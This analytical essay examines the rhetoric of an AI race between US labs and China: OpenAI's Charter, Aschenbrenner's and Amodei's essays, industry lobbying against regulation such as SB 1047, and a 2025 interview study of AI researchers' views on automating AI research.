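OpenAI put some of Brockman's caution into its Charter, published in April 2018. It was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

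In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a competitor win, which few companies do. But the promise covers only rivals that OpenAI itself judges to be well-meaning and careful, so neither of the usual reasons to fear a rival's win applies to them. The Charter contains no such promise about rivals that OpenAI distrusts, which are the harder case. Given what the founders had written about DeepMind, it isn't clear that DeepMind, their main competitor, would have qualified.

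The Charter also argues that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be "insufficient". This gives people who worry about safety a reason to build powerful AI quickly, even if they don't believe that the winner takes everything. According to the Charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its research in general over time, but thought that sharing safety research would become more important.

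In the same year, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both an AI race and talk of one could be harmful. They worried that such talk would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and would make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. They asked what the research community could do, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

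Talk alone could start a race between players who do best by copying their rival, like those in the middle range of the two-player example. If they hear that the rival is racing, they should race too, even if the story is false, and the rival then has a reason to do the same. But keeping quiet doesn't help if the rival really is racing, so whether the rhetoric is harmful depends a lot on whether it is true.

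### From rival companies to China

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). To prevent this, he proposed driving AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", according to Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*. The essay ended with "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

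Andreessen asserts that there is a race, that a Chinese win would be terrible and that the West should hurry. He gives a weaker argument that the winner's advantage would last. He expects China to spread its authoritarian uses of AI around the world, which could happen without an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage. He also thinks that AI has no goals and won't decide to kill anyone. This belief matters as much as his view of China, because anyone who shares it has little reason to slow down.

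*VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He was also investing in AI startups. The press covered the essay widely, but that coverage doesn't show how many engineers it persuaded.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security, according to a reading guide from Aalborg University. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes.

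Aschenbrenner makes all four claims, mostly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that:

1. AI will do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.
2. The leader will therefore have "complete dominance" over everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons.
3. China can still catch up, because it builds power plants faster than the United States and could easily steal the key algorithms from American labs.
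4. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army and police force might never lose power.

Aschenbrenner concludes that "the United States must win", but he also argues that a larger lead allows more caution. He expects the intelligence explosion to be very dangerous, and thinks the leader may need to pause for six months partway through to make sure its systems are safe. The leader could do that and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. The 2013 race model gives the same result when all competitors know each other's capabilities.

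A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by making its technology harder to copy. Aschenbrenner wants both, but his most urgent demand is for better security at the labs, which would lengthen the lead without speeding anyone up. Going faster works only if China doesn't speed up in response. If it does, the lead stays the same and both countries reach the dangerous period sooner.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" as long as the race is close. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would offer China a deal in which the United States shares the benefits of superintelligence and doesn't interfere in China's affairs, and China accepts limits on its own AI. This would shrink the value gap, much as the agreements in the Intelligence Rising games did. But by then the United States would have little need to keep its side of the bargain, and China would know it.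 Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at about that time.

Aschenbrenner's essays were read well beyond the labs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) held a seminar on them that September, Aalborg made the China chapter required reading, and an EA Forum post called *Summary of Situational Awareness* condensed the series for readers interested in AI safety. This shows that people read the essays, but not how many agreed with them. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks back at the forecasts and finds the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics.

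Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace* later in 2024. Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, but it also proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would have "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, equates this with a decisive strategic advantage. That may go too far, because a coalition that still has to win other countries over with benefits doesn't have the "complete world domination" in Bostrom's definition.

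Mateusz credits these two essays, more than any others, with making the idea of a race for world dominance prominent in 2024. People had talked about an AI race with China for years, but it was often unclear whether they meant more than ordinary economic competition. Mateusz's account is one reader's judgement, and nobody seems to have measured the change among engineers.

Both authors had worked on AI safety, and some other safety researchers supported the idea too. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes it, wrote that the strategy was gaining ground in national security, technology and AI safety circles. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he adds that some supporters privately call it "crush China". Tegmark also describes a split in the safety community. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to build it, which is very close to what Altman told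 Musk in 2015. Tegmark objects, in a line Mateusz quotes, that this is "a suicide race", because both sides lose if either one finishes.

### Is China racing?

The critics' most direct reply is that China, the main rival, isn't racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, made this case with Kristy Loke in The Wire China in 2025, and also wrote a paper about it, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. They say China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and the government was mainly trying to get businesses to use AI. They conclude that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it.

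The evidence about China's plans in 2025 is a good reply to anyone who says that China is already racing to AGI, but Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and expects rapid progress and enormous profits to wake it. The 2025 evidence can't settle what China would do in an intelligence explosion.

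However, Mateusz warns that a Manhattan Project for AGI, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, could draw China into the race that the project was meant to win. If so, Aschenbrenner's forecast might come true partly because people believed it. His best defence is that China would have noticed AGI anyway, but that can't be tested now.

### Could a short lead be decisive?

Even if China does race, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, doubts that the winner would keep its advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he argues that AI development has no finish line, because no single level of capability makes its owner all-powerful. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its controls on chip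 exports. New Chinese models performed within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price.

Aschenbrenner could accept all of this. He predicted that China would catch up if American labs didn't improve their security, and he most fears a gap of two or three months. The two mainly disagree about how much such a gap would matter if AI took over AI research.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, which is at least ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30, but a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years. For three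 months to equal 25 years, militaries would have to both design and build new weapons 100 times as fast as normal.

So for a lead of mere months to be decisive, the explosion has to be much faster than that, or the side that is ahead has to win without many new weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests the second. The first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them, which needs no factories. They might also design new bioweapons, or direct a small number of drones to threaten every enemy leader.

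Some evidence suggests the process has started. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next models. He thought AI might be able to build its own successor without help in one or two years. He imagined the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can take ten mental steps for every one of ours, and asked whether a dictator or a rogue company could use it to gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole". He also noted that the physical world may slow these systems down, so progress may not speed up tenfold.

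Mateusz accepts that AI may eventually improve itself but points out that nobody knows what this requires or where it stops. He also doubts that far greater power is enough for one country to impose its will on another. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island, who have driven off nearly every visitor with Stone Age technology, but this example is weaker because no modern state has had much reason to conquer them.

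Both sides of this argument cite Iraq, which suggests that "decisive" has two meanings. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in about 100 hours in 1991, but after the 2003 invasion the United States couldn't make Iraq into the country it wanted. Destroying a rival's army or its AI programme takes much less power than ruling its people. To keep its lead, a winner may only need to stop everyone else from building a rival AI. Mateusz's examples are therefore better evidence against "complete world domination" than against a permanent lead.

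Graylin objects that a three-month lead could end before the American military was able to use it. The military can take more than a year to certify a new model for secret work, and it reportedly planned its recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. It could skip certification in an emergency, but Graylin thinks the lead would then be useful only for an all-out surprise attack, and that the other side would retaliate with devastating force. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and disable the enemy's nuclear weapons first. They disagree mainly about whether that is possible, and a government would have to be very sure it was before trying.

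Graylin also points to hacking, where he says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's Mythos model. This shows that one company's lead can disappear quickly. But both companies are American, so it is weak evidence about China, and neither model came out of a full intelligence explosion.

He would replace the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence. The United States is chasing it alone and will go hungry, while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. But people with winner-take-all beliefs think one hunter can catch this stag and keep all of it. The game is built on the assumption that they are wrong, so it can't be an argument against them.

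If the lead isn't decisive, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with two hostile powers that have better weapons than before but still can't defeat each other. Even if the United States came out ahead, it would have to decide what to do with a lead too small to dictate terms. He finds that most advocates of racing don't discuss this, although Amodei does to some extent.

### Lab leaders on slowing down in 2026

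In an April 2026 blog post, Altman criticised a belief very like the one in his early emails. He wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* (2026) quotes him describing the ring as "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

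Later that month, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of how OpenAI would operate. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) notes that the statement doesn't repeat the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer rival.

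The Charter promised a unilateral concession to a rival that OpenAI trusts, and gave a typical trigger. Altman's new statement points towards a coordinated slowdown, which could include rivals that OpenAI doesn't trust. A coordinated slowdown is more useful in a race between enemies, and the race models would lead us to expect a lab that wants to win but fears a catastrophe to favor one. But Altman is only predicting what OpenAI will need to do, and he doesn't say what would trigger the slowdown or how the labs would check on each other.

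Amodei moved towards binding rules but kept the national-security framing. In his January essay, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. This is an objection to a slowdown by the democracies alone. It rules out a coordinated slowdown only if nobody could enforce one, and Amodei saw no way to enforce it.

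In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for tougher regulation. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. He adds that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, perhaps fairly soon, and that stronger measures may then be necessary.

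These rules could slow American labs, since a lab that expects to fail the tests has a reason to spend more time on safety. But a power to block releases wouldn't necessarily stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally for AI research, which is where an intelligence explosion would start. The rules also wouldn't bind Chinese labs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the essay as treating AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states, so a reader could come away wanting both stricter tests at home and a faster race against rivals abroad.

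These essays reach powerful readers quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) disclosed that the press received Anthropic's January essay before publication. The June essay came out on the 11th, and the next day the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two most advanced models. By June 15, Fudan University in Shanghai had published an analysis of both events, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), so an American lab leader who writes about staying ahead of China should expect people there to read it within a week.

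## What companies tell governments and recruits

A company that tells a government America must stay ahead of China usually wants something, such as a contract, a subsidy or the end of a rule. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The quotation comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on the 2026 study *When the Chips are Down*.

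In their study, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how technology companies used the message that the United States is racing China in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings from 2017 to 2025. Liu also wrote the article, which relies on examples. The examples show that companies used the message for many purposes, but not how often they lobbied without mentioning China, or whether officials would have acted differently if nobody had mentioned it.

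### How the message grew

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used the plan to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over users' data, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) warned the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, describes companies and security officials using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules.

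Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, according to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, often compared Chinese and US government spending on AI, but his ratios varied widely. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In a statement to the Senate, he put China's government spending for 2023 at $14.75 billion, 2.7 times the $5.5 billion requested in the United States. He also said that China had spent ten times as much on military AI in 2020, "proportionally". These figures measure different things, so they could all be right, but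 they leave out private spending, which is far higher in the United States.

In 2021, a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. President Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the following month, the winner-take-all belief became popular among officials, who thought that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The chip restrictions became a way to stop China from building it first.

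Many of the people who brought these ideas into government were worried about AI catastrophes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also says the plan to hold China back through chips came from AI alignment circles and Washington think tanks. Transformer names two research organisations, CSET and RAND, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

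The study's authors have links to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The article discloses all this. The authors are criticising groups that share their funder, so it would be hard to dismiss the study as an attack on the funder's opponents. Still, a foundation that worries about AI catastrophes might well welcome criticism of companies that lobby against safety rules.

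It is hard to tell whether the companies persuaded the politicians or the politicians persuaded the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of congressional hearings held in 2023 and 2024, supports the view that the companies did the persuading. Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI with American values, and several senators then repeated the link, though they may have already agreed with it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the industry as having "adopted" a national-security framing that politicians such as Vice President JD Vance were also using. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, attributes the framing mainly to state actors and policy pundits. Most likely each side made it easier for the other to keep using these arguments.

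### Three pitches

In 2017, Sam Altman asked the American government for billions of dollars for OpenAI, according to the New Yorker's account, summarised in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). He told intelligence officials that the company had to keep pace with China, which he said had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly said, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it. The officials looked into the claim and found no such project, and one of them later called it "a sales pitch".

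In their emails at the time, OpenAI's founders feared that Google's DeepMind would win and that China would steal their work. Intelligence officials had little reason to fund a victory over Google. Altman may still have believed the rumour, since Beijing published its AI plan that same year, and the description of his claim as a "sales pitch" is one unnamed official's opinion. But he repeated the claim in several meetings without evidence, so it is a better guide to what he thought would persuade officials than to what China was doing.

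Scale AI made its pitch in public. On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, it ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the words "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Wang told Semafor that he was acting because the new White House planned to support new technology and wanted the industry's advice, as Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported. The advertisement pointed readers to a letter in which Scale AI made five requests:

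1. Spend more on AI, and divide the money as leading companies do, with about 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms.
2. Review regulations that affect the AI workforce.
3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, which mostly means putting its data in order.
4. Produce the cheapest energy in the world.
5. Regulate AI by its uses, and have a federal agency develop standards for testing frontier models.

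Wang wrote that the government was putting roughly 90% of its AI investment into algorithms and neglecting data, which is what Scale sells. In the letter, he called the contest a war and warned that America might fall behind and stay behind, but he never mentioned AGI and was mainly describing a competition to put AI to use. He also recommended testing frontier models, so a company can talk about war and still ask for some safety measures, at least when they apply mostly to other companies.

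OpenAI's pitch is the most detailed. In March 2025, the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent a 15-page submission. It opens with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI gave a reason involving China for each of its five groups of proposals:

| Subject | What OpenAI wrote about China | What OpenAI wanted |
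|---|---|---|
| State laws | Chinese companies are harder to hold to these laws, so they gain when American ones comply | Protection from state rules on frontier-model security for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme |
| Exports | China will push other countries to adopt its AI | Freer sales of chips to more countries, with China still cut off |
| Copyright | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work anyway | A continued right to train on copyrighted work |
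| Infrastructure | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by China | Tax credits, loans, power lines and faster permits |
| Government use | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | Faster approval and purchase of AI tools, and paid work on classified models |

OpenAI used its strongest winner-take-all language about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers can train freely on copyrighted work and American companies can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". His claim assumes that access to this data would decide the race and that the loser could never catch up, but he didn't argue for either assumption.

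Some of OpenAI's own figures are evidence against a lasting lead. The submission says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If so, what only the leader can offer today will be cheap in a year or two, and any advantage from one model will be short-lived. Lehane also wrote that each further step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before it, which would make even a short lead very valuable. A government would need to know which effect is bigger to tell whether this race has a permanent winner.

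In *OpenAI #11*, the AI commentator Zvi called the opening "full jingoism" and preferred Anthropic's submission, but also disliked how much Anthropic had sidelined existential risk. Both labs therefore seem to have presented their views in a way the Trump administration would like. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had worried in its Charter about a race that left no time for safety precautions.

### The campaign against SB 1047

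In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A rule like this ought to appeal to a lab that wants to be careful but is afraid of losing to its competitors, because they would have to be careful too. The message about China revives that fear, because a law that slows every American lab doesn't slow the Chinese ones.

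The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that warned Californians that the AI safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". *Lies and deception*, Lovely's very critical account of the campaign, reports that the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. In August, OpenAI (2024) sent Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, a letter opposing it and supporting federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead". Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

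The bill's failure doesn't show that the argument about China defeated it, because opponents also had other objections. According to Fortune (2024), they called the bill vague and said it would leave developers liable for what their customers did, hurt small startups and open-source projects, and concentrate power in a few big companies. Several well-known researchers opposed it, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that by December, Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had been one of the bill's loudest critics, was tired of investors leading the debate on regulation.

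The argument about China also doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred federal rules to state ones. A strict federal law would slow American labs just as much and would do no more to slow Chinese ones. A better reason is that fifty different state laws are expensive to follow. Seven months after telling Wiener that it supported federal regulation, OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" federal scheme in its submission to the White House, and named SB 1047 as the kind of law that companies that joined should be protected from.

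OpenAI used the argument again in California in August 2025, writing in a letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from "regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards" (OpenAI, 2025). The company asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had tied up its aerospace companies in rules. The same year, a group funded by Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its head warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. The policies it opposes include those that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

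Politicians in both parties say similar things. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by outracing it "in innovation", and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

### From a race to AGI to a race for customers

The Trump administration still treated AI as a race, but redefined winning as getting most of the world to buy American AI technology, which officials call diffusion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

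Selling advanced chips to China is close to arming an enemy if the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, but if the contest is for customers, every Chinese company that uses American chips is a small victory. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees, and has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how national-security experts in Washington objected when the administration let Nvidia resume selling some chips to China, around the time it published an Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on the cover.

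Companies were already using both versions of the race. In its submission, OpenAI described America as approaching AGI and also asked the government to make sure the country was "winning diffusion". Scale AI predicted in its comments on the plan that countries might soon have to choose between Western and Chinese technology. The final plan, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), kept the older race as well. It calls for America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and to lead in applying them.

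Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a version of this argument to other countries too. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Huang told a meeting of G20 ministers in September 2026 that the worst outcome would be to not take advantage of AI and be "left behind". All of those countries can buy chips, even though most have no chance of winning a race to AGI.

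A race for customers can still have a lasting winner, because switching is expensive once a country's companies and ministries have built their systems on one supplier's technology. This is the ordinary market argument for winner-take-all, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage. This argument should also make people less afraid of safety rules. A three-month delay to the most advanced model might matter enormously during an intelligence explosion, but a supplier would rarely lose a country's business for good over it, especially if the older models were cheap and worked well.

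Companies argued against regulation whether or not officials expected AGI soon. When officials expected it soon, companies said that regulation would help China get there first, and when officials stopped expecting it, companies said that regulation would help China win the market. Because their position stayed the same while their reasons changed so much, some of these companies may have chosen the position before the reasons. This isn't proof, because different people were in charge under the two presidents, and regulation can slow down sales as well as research.

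By July 2026, companies were citing American leadership in arguments against each other. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had privately warned officials that Chinese firms were catching up by training on the outputs of American models. People in Washington were also discussing a ban on open models, meaning those with downloadable weights. Huang then published an open letter, signed by more than 100 companies, that urged the government to leave these models alone, arguing that American leadership depended on them. The signers included Google, Microsoft and IBM, but not Anthropic.

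### Is the concern sincere, and is it justified?

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from a rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. AI companies fit this description because they know more about AI than the officials they advise, and nearly everything they request in the name of the race would also make them money.

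Labs that want chips kept from Chinese competitors and a chipmaker that wants to sell to those competitors are both following their interests, but both may believe what they say. What people say when they have nothing to sell is better evidence of their beliefs. Elon Musk warned in 2017 that China would do "whatever it takes" to get OpenAI's technology, and he did so in a private email to the other founders, who had no contract to offer. Dario Amodei has argued for a democratic lead in long essays as well as in lobbying. NonZero Newsletter, which is critical of Silicon Valley's hawks, calls Amodei's views on China "more genuinely ideological, and less opportunistic" than Altman's, though that is only one commentator's reading.

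There are also good reasons to take China seriously. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. In April 2026, the chairman of a House committee called chip smuggling a "pervasive threat" at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", according to *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026). Graylin, who doubts that the race has a finish line, still accepts that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine".

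David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues for export controls by comparing chip production. He cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Leaders of Chinese AI companies say a lack of chips holds them back most. Feith concludes that China is weakest in computing power, and that the United States will keep its advantage only if American policies protect that advantage.

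Similar figures can also make the American lead in computing power look comfortable. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and four American companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan said the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, but Chan doesn't think it does. Transformer quotes Chan as saying that Chinese developers are also competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. OpenAI described the American lead as "not wide" and narrowing, which fits the quality of the models much better than the supply of chips. The supply of chips may matter more than the quality of the models if an intelligence explosion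 depends on computing power.

The evidence for concern mostly supports the claim that China is a serious competitor that will take American technology where it can. It gives much weaker support to the claim that China is racing to AGI to dominate everyone else. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main plan for its AI industry, known as AI+, doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan mentions it only as something to "explore". The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which is necessary for a serious state project, according to Transformer.

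Even if the concern about China is fully justified, it supports some requests much better than others. It directly justifies protecting model weights from Chinese spies. A right to train on copyrighted books needs more argument, because someone has to show that America would lose its lead without them. Citing China in every request makes the weaker ones look as urgent as the stronger ones.

### What recruits hear

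Companies also have to persuade engineers, who can often choose between several employers. Much less is known about how they do this. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of racing or national-security themes in AI companies' job advertisements, so there is no reliable comparison of how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Scale AI, Palantir and the Chinese labs describe themselves to recruits.

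What companies tell governments is a poor guide to what they tell recruits, because the message depends on the audience. According to Kanchwala, Altman stressed urgency and national competition when talking to officials, but he discussed the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination with people who cared about safety. Many of the researchers a lab wants to hire care about safety, so an engineer who joined OpenAI in those years may never have heard that the company was in a race with China.

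OpenAI's early emails suggest that its founders relied on the company's mission, openness and money to attract people. A recruit could be drawn by any of these without believing that the winner takes everything.

A lab can also make the race attractive without mentioning a country. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, describes the American idea of AGI as "a heroic narrative" in which one lab takes humanity into a new era. This narrative could appeal to an ambitious engineer who has no interest in geopolitics. Webster finds little of it in most Chinese discussion of AI, though this observation is about public debate rather than job advertisements.

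A useful comparison would record the exact wording and date of each company's careers page, since companies can rewrite these pages at any time. It would code separately for mission, safety, racing, nation, and pay or computing power, and would also code what each theme is used to argue for. A simple count would score Scale's letter to Trump for safety, racing, nation and computing power, but would miss that its section on safety is called "Ensure safety without stifling innovation" and that the letter as a whole is about winning a war.

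Even a very good comparison of these messages would show only what companies think will persuade people. A recruit may ignore the slogan and take the job for the salary or the colleagues. A company could also end up with staff who agree with its message without having changed anyone's mind, because people who like the message apply and others go elsewhere. To distinguish this selection from persuasion, researchers would have to ask engineers about the race before they apply for jobs and again after a year or two at the company.

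## Interviews and first-hand accounts from inside the labs

Essays and lobbying documents show what leaders want other people to think, but learning what engineers think requires asking them. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger did this on a small scale in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Some current and former staff have also written about their colleagues, and a few visitors have described Chinese labs.

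### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk. Seven had written papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight came from related conference workshops. The interviewers found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked at nonprofits or other companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August or September 2025.

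Selecting people who have written about an intelligence explosion is a good way to collect a range of arguments but not to find out how common they are, because these people have thought about the subject far more than most of their colleagues. The sample also includes only seven current lab employees, so one person's answer changes that group's result by 14 percentage points.

Field drew up the list of themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare groups, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each transcript. Most of the other figures are counts of transcripts in which a theme came up, so they may leave out people who agreed with a theme but never raised it.

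Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. Concentration of power came up in six transcripts. In one of these, a former frontier-lab researcher described a "winner-take-all" dynamic in which the first to automate AI research gains permanent control over the future of AI development. This is the study's clearest statement of the belief, and the researcher was worried about it. The interviewers asked about an intelligence explosion but not whether the winner would keep its lead, so the one mention in 25 interviews can't be used to estimate how many researchers hold this belief.

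According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of their advanced systems for internal use. In the detailed results, only ten of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. Four expected labs to release them, and six thought it would depend on things like the company or the government. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from the abstract's.

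In 12 transcripts, people said that labs would hold these models back to preserve a competitive advantage, since a released model could speed up a rival's research. But in 10 transcripts, people thought financial pressure would push labs to release them. A startup founder said that labs want to win against each other and that "holding a model back is expensive", because they have to show investors growing revenue. Both groups expected fierce competition, and neither prediction depends on one lab winning permanently. In three transcripts, people doubted that labs could keep an advantage at all, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

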